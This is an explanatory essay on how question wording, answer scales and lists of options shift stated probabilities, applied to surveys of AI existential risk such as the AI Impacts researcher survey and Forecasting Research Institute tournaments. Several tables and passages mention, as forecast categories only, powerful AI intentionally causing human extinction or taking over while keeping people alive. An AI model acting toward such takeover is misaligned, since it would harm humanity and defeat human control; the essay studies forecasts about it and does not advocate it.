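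Anchoring can't explain everything about the fault trees either. The pruned tree had four branches, so its ignorance prior for "all other problems" was 25%, and the full tree implied a belief of about 47%. If anchoring were the only cause, the students' answer would be a weighted average of the two and so lie between them, but they answered 14%. Anchoring also affected the answers to the full tree, but allowing for that doesn't help, because no weight w between 0 and 1 fits the answers to both trees. Some of the missing causes must not have come to mind, or the students must have read the remaining branches broadly enough to include them. Fox and Clemen argue that older explanations of this kind can't fully account for partition dependence, but the students' answers suggest that anchoring alone can't either.

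Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, study experts who answer surveys online or in a workbook, without an interviewer. Their model is also a weighted average, but it includes two more anchors, both carried over from the expert's answers to earlier questions. A person's p(doom) could therefore depend on their earlier answers as well as on the options offered.

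### The 2024 replication

Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments were small, with 42 to 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies in 2024 with 603 Americans recruited online. They published their plan before collecting the data. Half of the participants got the yes-or-no wording of every question, and the other half got the list wording.

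The table gives the average answers. Its last column shows the value of w at which the linear model would produce the gap between the two groups.

| Event | Ignorance prior: yes-or-no / list | Average answer: yes-or-no / list | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 32% / 27% | 0.85 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse scoring title | 50% / 14% | 28% / 25% | 0.92 |
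| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 50% / 3% | 20% / 18% | 0.96 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 0.53 |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 0.69 |

All five gaps are in the predicted direction, but they vary greatly in size. The lacrosse result passed only one of the two main statistical tests, and the share-price result failed both. Of the 11 effect sizes that Ding and Feldman compared with the original study, one matched, seven were smaller, and three were too small to distinguish from zero.

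The fourth study, which offered a bet, also failed to replicate. Participants chose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's stock rose the most that day. In the original experiment, which used General Motors, 23% took the risky option under the yes-or-no wording and 11% under the list wording. In the replication, 21% and 24% did, a small difference in the opposite direction. The replication was not exact, because its bet was imaginary, whereas the original study paid some participants according to their choices. Still, there is much better evidence that a list of options changes the probability people state than that it changes what they do.

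Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful", but FORRT, an organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, records it as mixed. Ding and Feldman's description depends partly on a rule they added after seeing the results, which counted the study with three questions as a success if two of them worked. "Mixed" may be a little harsh, since the weekday and job-offer results were clear.

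The earlier example used a w of 0.6, which is towards the strong end of the effect Ding and Feldman observed. With a w of 0.85, the value implied by the Sunday question, the man whose evidence supports 10% would answer 16%, 13.5%, 11.5% and 17.5% to the same four lists. His answers would then span six points instead of sixteen. A difference of that size can still make two people who agree look as if they disagree, but it is too small to make an optimist look like a pessimist.

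These averages may not describe most individuals. On the Sunday question, 48% of participants given the list wording answered within five points of 14%, compared with 34% of those given the yes-or-no wording. The shares answering within five points of 50% were 11% and 19%. So the gap may come from a minority who simply gave the figure the wording suggested, while the wording barely affected most people. If so, a survey average would be off by a few points, but an individual's p(doom) could be off by a lot or not at all.

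Participants who happened to answer the share-price question first showed the expected gap, with averages of 22% and 14%, but puzzlingly, everyone else showed no real gap. Answering other questions beforehand may have made people more careful. However, only one of the two tests supported a difference even among those who answered the share-price question first. Ding and Feldman concluded that the order probably mattered very little.

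### What knowledge does and doesn't fix

Fox and Clemen found in two of their five studies that the bias shrinks when people know more about the subject. Knowing how to elicit probabilities evidently doesn't fully prevent it, because in another study they also found the bias among leading experts in decision analysis, the discipline that advises organisations on how to obtain probabilities from people.

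In *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich tested the effect of learning directly. Participants watched a sequence of coloured shapes and then judged how likely each feature was. Their answers fell between how often they had seen the feature and the ignorance prior, which gives every possible value an equal probability. People who were more confident about what they had learned were usually less biased towards the prior, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters made the prior especially obvious.

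That is discouraging for forecasts about AI, because nobody has been able to observe many civilisations building advanced AI and count how many survived. An AI researcher's knowledge of how neural networks learn should help with questions about next year's models, but it is less clear that it counts as knowledge of the subject when the question is how the century will end. None of these experiments concerned AI, but researchers have also varied the wording and options in surveys about AI itself.

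Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove the effect. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two studies in which people gave a lower and an upper probability, and both bounds depended on the partition. But when the wording suggested one partition and the correct one was different, some people widened their range to cover both. On the Sunday question, such a person might say "between 14% and 50%". From this imprecise answer, the listener can at least tell that the person sees two ways of dividing the possibilities, which a single answer of 30% would hide.

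### Market prices

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay out if an event occurs, so a ticket's price works as a probability. These prices might be more accurate than answers to a questionnaire, because traders lose money if they misjudge probabilities, and a few clear-headed ones can profit from everyone else's mistakes. The economist Ulrich Sonnemann and his colleagues tested this in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013).

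Sonnemann and his colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which 192 participants bet on financial, sporting and weather events, and a field experiment that lasted several weeks during basketball and football competitions. In the basketball markets, some traders could bet separately on a team winning 4–7 games and on its winning 8–11, while others had a single bet on 4–11. Because the probabilities of the two smaller ranges add up to that of the full range, the two separate bets should together cost the same as the single one. In both experiments, dividing a range in this way raised its total price.

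They also examined two sets of real market data. In one, traders at large financial institutions bet on economic statistics before their release, and prices again leaned towards giving each range on offer an equal share. The other covered nine years of horse racing and, according to Caltech, 6.3 million starts. Bettors overrated long shots more in races with fewer horses. Anchoring predicts this, because the ignorance prior for a weak horse is 20% in a field of five and 5% in a field of twenty.

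The data from real markets are weaker evidence than the experiments, because nobody assigned horses to races at random and people may overbet on long shots for other reasons. Sonnemann and his colleagues accept that a separate theory might explain any one of the four results, but they argue that no rival theory explains all four.

Traders can profit from correcting the bias only if somebody offers both the combined bet and the separate bets. If the combined bet sold for 40 cents and the two separate bets for 25 cents each, a trader could buy the first, sell the other two and keep 10 cents whatever happened. When everyone trades on the same list of options, she has no second price to compare with the first. A market on the outcome of AI would usually have one fixed list too, and its traders would have even less reason to correct the price of a bet on extinction, since nobody could collect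 on it.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

In the experiments so far, people had a list and a few minutes. People who think about AI for a living may spend months on detailed scenarios, but a result in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) suggests that this may not make their probabilities more stable.

Tetlock ran scenario exercises with specialists on political futures, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. He asked them to divide the broad possibilities into more specific ones, imagine how each could come about, and judge how likely it was. The probabilities they gave these specific futures summed to more than 1, although only one of them could happen. Each future became more believable as the experts imagined it in detail, and they didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

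The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. They were generally his most accurate forecasters. Their willingness to imagine other outcomes usually protected them from overconfidence, but here it led them to find too many futures plausible at once. The experts he calls hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea, dismissed most of the scenarios and so inflated their probabilities less.

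Scenario exercises can still keep people from overlooking a possible future. A few hours spent imagining other kinds of machine might have helped the planners in van der Heijden's story. But these exercises can also make people overestimate how likely a future is once they have noticed it.

Scaling the inflated numbers back so that they sum to 100% doesn't necessarily restore the original judgment. Suppose a woman initially gives doom a 10% probability. After a scenario exercise, she gives 6%, 8% and 7% to three kinds of doom and 30%, 30% and 45% to three other futures, for a total of 126%. Dividing each number by 1.26 makes her probabilities coherent again, but doom is now about 17% rather than 10%, because the exercise inflated it more than the other futures.

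If the exercise had listed one kind of doom and five kinds of survival, it might well have lowered her probability of doom. The same effect is a problem for comparing a safety researcher's p(doom) with a technology investor's, because one may have spent years imagining specific ways AI could end in disaster while the other imagined specific ways it could go well.

### When the list teaches something

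Not every such shift is an error. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for why people neglect the "all other" branch, which differ in how far they imply a mistake by the person answering. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of causes that are not on the page. The second is ambiguity. A person who thinks of a corroded battery cable may not know whether it belongs under the battery or somewhere else, and may put it under a heading the researcher did not intend. The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes.

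Trusting the categories on offer is often sensible. If a mechanic gives a customer a list of four likely faults, the customer should think those four more likely than before. Similarly, someone with no settled view about AI who sees "permanent rule by a small group using AI" in a survey by respected researchers can reasonably infer that the researchers take that outcome seriously.

A longer list can also improve people's estimates. Many people have never considered that AI might leave humanity alive but powerless. If they see this outcome on a list, realise they would call it doom and raise their p(doom), the higher number is probably the better one. Similarly, the longer fault tree gave the students a fuller picture of why cars fail than the pruned one did.

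Neither defence applies to the Sunday question, because everyone already knows that a week has seven days, and "the hottest day will be Sunday" contains no information about the weather. The effect averaged five percentage points in the replication, which may be a better guide to pure anchoring than the much larger distortions in the fault trees. The weekday question, which is just as uninformative, produced a gap of ten points.

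Credibility is also a poor defence of a survey as a whole, even if it is a good defence of each person's answer. In these experiments, researchers assign the wordings at random. Each participant may be right to learn something from her list, since she doesn't know that other lists exist. But if one random half of a group says 14% and the other half says 26%, the difference comes from the questionnaires and is not evidence about AI. A newspaper that reports either figure as "what experts believe" is partly reporting the researcher's choice of wording.

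A one-sided reminder can mislead in a similar way. If a question accurately describes three ways AI could kill everyone and then adds a single line reading "none of these", people learn about three dangers but not about the treaties, technical fixes or disappointing AI progress that might prevent them.

Asking the same people again later would help distinguish learning from anchoring. Someone who learned about a real danger from a five-option list should still take it into account a month later, when the only options are doom and no doom. If she was instead starting from an equal share for each option, her starting point will move from one-fifth to one-half. Similarly, someone who learned from the longer list that AI progress could stall has a reason to keep her p(doom) low when she gets the shorter question, whereas under the anchoring model it goes back up.

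## Do AI forecasts shift with the wording and the answer options?

Estimates of AI risk do shift with the question, in one case by a factor of 750,000, but a shift isn't always partition dependence. There are three possibilities:

- **Partition effect:** the event stays the same and the list of alternative outcomes changes.
- **Scale effect:** the event and the alternatives stay the same, but people answer in a different form, such as odds instead of percentages.
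- **Different event:** the questions look alike but ask about different things, so the answers ought to differ.

Most of the known examples from AI surveys are scale effects or different events.

### Four questions for AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. The results show what researchers thought three years ago. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, which the survey's lead author wrote in October 2025, the group ran it again in 2024 and the results were "coming soon", but nobody seems to have published them yet.

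Almost everyone in the 2023 survey divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The options ran from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The researchers also asked participants one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Question | People | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
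|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. In Tversky and Koehler's study of causes of death, the probabilities of the parts added up to more than that of the whole, but here a single part got a higher probability than the whole.

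The doubling makes the difference look larger than it is, because many people give round answers of exactly 5% or 10%. The share who answered 10% or more rose by only four percentage points, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a difference that arises by chance), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The smaller 2022 survey also produced medians of 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

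Naming loss of control may have made extinction easier to imagine. But some researchers may have assumed that humans can't control AI and judged how likely extinction would then be, which is a conditional probability and can properly be higher. So either the description affected their estimates, much like unpacking, or they were judging two different events. This isn't a partition effect, because both questions had the same two possible answers, yes and no.

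The version with a 100-year limit describes a different event, so its lower mean is to be expected. Taken at face value, the means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century.

### Did five options lower the answer?

Of the survey's questions, the five-way question comes closest to a test of partition dependence. Its "extremely bad" option seems at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Both differences should raise the probability, but the mean was 9.0%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question.

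Anchoring on the list would produce a gap in this direction, because the ignorance prior falls from 1/2 to 1/5. In the linear model from the previous section, the two means would imply a weight w of 0.76 and evidence that supports a probability of about 5.5%. That weight is well within the range that Ding and Feldman's replication implied.

But a w of 0.76 doesn't fit the rest of the data, because it would rule out answers below 12% on the direct question, and at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. The two questions also had the same median, so the gap came from people who gave high answers. Some of them may have written "50%" to mean "I have no idea", which is easy on a yes-or-no question and harder when five numbers must sum to 100%.

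The 2022 results are stronger evidence against the anchoring explanation. The options were the same, but the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, only about two points below the mean for the direct question. That year's direct question had 149 respondents, but a gap of seven points would probably still have shown up. Since the event and the assumptions also differ between the two questions, this is at best a possible partition effect.

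Whether researchers appear to have become less worried also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean answer to the direct question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

An advantage of the five-way question over all three direct ones is that it shows what people expect if the worst doesn't happen. About 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the people who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

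### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

The survey also included two versions of a question about when machines would be able to outperform people at everything. Some participants estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

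The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would master all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys since 2016, but they don't know why.

They do list some differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, participants had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought hard about that last job may well choose a later date. That would be another case of unpacking, here of the reasons full automation might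 take a long time. Some participants may also have been forecasting adoption despite the instructions, so the result could mix a wording effect with forecasts of a different event. Neither question offered a list of outcomes, so the result can't show whether partitions affect forecasts.

The answer format gives a cleaner comparison, because the event was the same and the researchers assigned the formats at random. For every milestone, half of the participants gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For the question about tasks, forecasts reached a 50% chance after 34 years with fixed periods and after 17 with fixed probabilities, so asking about fixed periods doubled the estimated wait. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and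 they gave the two equal weight.

The published date also depends on how the researchers process the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment calls. So the year 2047 partly reflects these choices, along with the participants' beliefs and the question format they happened to get.

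### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest shift comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. The respondents first estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

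| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By comparison, expertise makes little difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, a sixfold difference.

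Both versions concern the same event, which either happens or doesn't, so this is not a partition effect. But the institute changed the scale and the examples at the same time.

The answer scale alone could shift forecasts a great deal. On a percentage scale, whole numbers from 1 to 99 come to mind easily, and someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance has to write 0.0001%. In the 1-in-X format, the same person writes 1,000,000 and can make the stated risk ten times smaller by typing one more zero. People also tend to use odds for rare events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events like elections.

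The examples could matter just as much. The two medians, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, are just beyond the rarest example, a newborn becoming president, at 1 in 10 million. We would expect this if people looked at the examples, decided that extinction was even less likely than the rarest one, and picked a somewhat bigger number.

Separating the two causes would take four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with one group in each pair shown examples. One reader of the institute's announcement proposed a similar test, in which some people would see the rare events written as percentages and others would see odds for fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die or dying in a car accident (about 1 in 100). If people who saw the rare events as percentages still gave low estimates, the examples would be the cause.

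The lower figure is a poor guide to what people really think. It implies that the end of humanity, from nuclear war, disease, AI and everything else combined, is fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning. Few people who had made that comparison would stand by both numbers. The 5%, on the other hand, may be too high, because a percentage scale does little to encourage answers below 1%.

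AI's share of the total extinction risk was similar in both versions. Dividing the median for AI by the median for total risk gives two-fifths in the percentage version and half in the odds version. The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how much of the danger came from AI, even though they had no stable idea of how large the danger was.

Nobody knows how far experts' estimates would move. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might influence their own participants to some degree. They note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, and take this as a sign that extra examples wouldn't lower those estimates radically.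 This is weak evidence, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

Even a much smaller effect would matter. The AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 3% for extinction caused by AI. If odds and examples lowered this by a factor of only 1,000, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. One of its first questions described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

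- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is an effective collaborator. It does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and cuts years of research to months or days.

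The question asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress. That leaves 49% for moderate progress.

A share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. Someone forecasting the panel's votes has to allow both for what AI might do and for how the panel might judge it:

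expected share = P(rapid) × s₁ + (1 − P(rapid)) × s₀

Here s₁ is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and s₀ is the share who would choose it anyway. A forecaster who wants the best score under LEAP's rule, which penalises squared errors, should report this expected share. The formula can also be run backwards, to find the beliefs that would lead someone to answer 23%:

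| If progress is rapid, share choosing "rapid" | If it is not, share choosing "rapid" | P(rapid) behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |

So the answer equals the forecaster's own probability of rapid progress if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. If she expects some disagreement, her own probability may be much lower than 23%.

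That calculation assumes everyone understood the question, but some participants didn't. At least one, an experienced forecaster, later said he had given his own probability of each scenario instead. The published average therefore mixes answers to at least two questions, in unknown proportions.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the problem, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the question because they could score it in 2030 by counting votes, even if people never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask about the panel's votes, but the institute could also have asked people directly for their own probabilities, as one critic suggested.

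Another complaint was that the question had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, which already involves a lot. The institute replied that "best match" covers this, because anyone who expects less can still choose the slow scenario as the closest. On that reading, every outcome falls under exactly one of the three options, but the labels may still have influenced people by suggesting what counts as slow. One of the institute's researchers said that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

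The experts may have been partly counting options, but we can't tell from their figures. With three options, the ignorance prior is 33% each, and two of the figures, 28% and 23%, are not far from that. Even if every answer were a probability, the same results could come from experts who ignored the list and whose evidence supported 28%, 49% and 23%, or from experts with a w of 0.6 whose evidence supported about 24%, 59% and 16%. A preference for the middle option could also explain why moderate progress got the highest figure. To tell these explanations apart, the institute would have to show some panellists a different list, perhaps with "rapid" split in two.

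In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) presented three scenarios with the same names to other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. They too asked which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, and they report the answers as probabilities.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
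| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These answers limit how strong anchoring can be. A quarter of the superforecasters gave rapid progress a probability of 5% or less, and in the linear model with three categories, an answer that low requires a w of at least 0.85. So at least some forecasters either paid little attention to the number of options or adjusted in a way the linear model doesn't describe.

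LEAP has since asked a question that avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. A majority either agrees or doesn't, so the answer is a probability rather than a share. However, the question is still about the panellists' opinion, and AGI could exist without a majority agreeing that it does.

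The same survey repeated a 2025 question in which people spread their probability over levels of impact, from minor inventions up to the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Repeating a question partly corrects for anchoring. In the linear model, a fixed list of options adds the same amount to both answers, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The measured change is somewhat smaller than the real change in expectations, but in the same direction.

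### An audience at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public event at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered the general extinction question from the 2023 survey of researchers. The audience's median answer was 50% before the talk and 70% after it, compared with 5% among the researchers.

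Most of that gap probably has little to do with wording. People who go to hear the author of a book with that title are not typical, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. But Kestin and Soares also changed the question in two ways.

People were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so they were estimating the probability of a different event from the one in the original question. Someone who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 5% to the original question and 50% to this one.

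They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. This could produce a scale effect, because six of the seven ranges lie at or above the researchers' median and anyone below 5% had to tick a box labelled "very unlikely or impossible". If people had ticked boxes at random, the midpoints of the ranges would have averaged 50%, close to the audience's actual average of 50.5% before the talk. This may well be a coincidence, since 93% of the same people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is unlikely if they were answering at random. But the survey had no comparison group with a blank space, so we can't tell how much the ranges affected the answers.

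The answer ranges make the talk's effect look larger. The median can only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another, so it rose by 20 points, while the average rose by about six. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The question was identical before and after, so wording can't explain this shift. The talk may have persuaded people, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with it.

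### What polls can tell us

The Harvard survey took its statement about a global priority word for word from one that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed in 2023. When other pollsters used the same statement, 70% of American voters agreed with it in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Agreement therefore ranged from about 40% to 93% depending on who answered, which suggests that wording often matters less than the choice of respondents.

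Wording probably matters less when a question like this asks people whether they agree with a sentence than when it asks for a probability of extinction, as in the question that produced the enormous shift among the college graduates. People can say whether they agree if they know which way they lean. Most have never had a reason to work out a precise probability of extinction, so the wording of the question influences their answer more.

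Small changes in wording can make almost no difference. In the 2023 survey, researchers answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half of them saw an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models, but the two groups gave practically the same answers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates a partition effect, because none changed only the list of outcomes. No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly gives AI forecasters, or language models, different lists of outcomes for the same event. The evidence that the choice of categories affects forecasts still comes from studies about cars, weather, sport and share prices.

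The experiment would not be hard to run. One group of AI researchers would give probabilities for two outcomes, extinction by 2100 and no extinction. Another group would give probabilities for five, extinction and four kinds of survival, with the same definition of extinction and the same percentage scale. If anchoring is about as strong as it was on the Sunday question in the replication, and the evidence supports a 10% probability of extinction, the two groups' average probabilities of extinction should differ by about 4.5 percentage points. Given how widely researchers' answers varied in 2023, about 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each of the three groups that answered the extinction questions in 2023 had more than 600 people.

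Language models would be easier to test than people. A researcher could put each version of the question to the same model thousands of times, in fresh conversations that carry nothing over from earlier answers, and measure how far the list of answer options moves a single forecaster. Asking the same person twice risks the carryover that Prava and colleagues describe, so experiments on people need separate groups and can measure only the average effect.

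## Do forecasters who disagree about extinction disagree about everything else?

Two people can answer the same question about AI, using the same definition of doom, and give probabilities more than a hundred times apart, a gap that wording can't explain. But the gap concerns only doom, and they may or may not disagree about the rest of the future. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and a much smaller follow-up in 2023 that had people with opposite views work together.

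### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The median answers for AI were:

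| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

A catastrophe here meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from other causes, but the difference was much larger for AI.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were examining the evidence methodically, but easier to understand if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be around to prove them wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short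 run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The contrast between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Some readers explained the deadlock more simply. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also debating a dozen other questions. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them.

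### Eight weeks with the other side

In a follow-up project that gave both sides more time, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. In the tournament, all 11 had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to give probabilities above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

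Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds. The skeptics also read essays on the case for worrying about AI, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

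Everyone estimated the probability of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The project's definition covered human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The collapse had to begin before 2100. A comfortable life under permanent AI rule would not count as a catastrophe.

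The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' final forecasts didn't overlap, as the highest among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

Most of the movement had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55% after deciding it was more likely that AI would take over but people would survive, for example because the AI would keep some of them to trade with distant aliens. This participant put about 10% on a takeover without extinction, so their probability of a takeover may not have changed, and the ten points may have moved to an outcome that the definition left out.

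The skeptics' changes were tiny in absolute terms, and some of their reasons were weak. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another moved the decimal point "with frankly very little in the way of logic". A third found that a chain of separate questions about AI risk gave a result about a hundred times lower than their direct forecast, and then halved the direct forecast to 0.1%. Someone else raised a forecast after realising that a collapse this century could count even if the last humans died in 2220, then lowered it after working out that such a poor world economy implied that about 85% of people had died.

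Rosenberg and colleagues judge that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is moderate evidence that their disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding.

### Ten futures by 2100

One participant suggested asking about more than existential catastrophe, and the survey that followed divided the century's outcomes into ten categories and "other". It assumed that nothing except AI causes extinction. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. It measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their own lives on a ten-point scale. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7, so a world that feels much like today's falls in the middle band.

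| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that nobody intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI or its users cut the population by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
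| Well-being below 4, mainly through AI without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| AI in wide use, well-being 4–8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| AI in wide use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The two groups agree closely on whether powerful AI will exist by 2100. They put the chance that it won't at 12% and 10%, so doubt about its arrival doesn't explain the skeptics' low p(doom).

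The two groups also give similar probabilities to disasters short of extinction. The medians for a halved population and for the two kinds of widespread misery add up to 8% for the concerned group and 7.5% for the skeptics. The skeptics give a higher median for each kind of misery.

The ratios become enormous for extinction. Before rounding, the concerned median is 800 times the skeptic median for intentional extinction by AI and 300 times for unintended extinction. For extinction through human misuse, it is only 18 times as high. On extinction, the groups mainly disagree about whether an AI would cause it without a human wanting it to.

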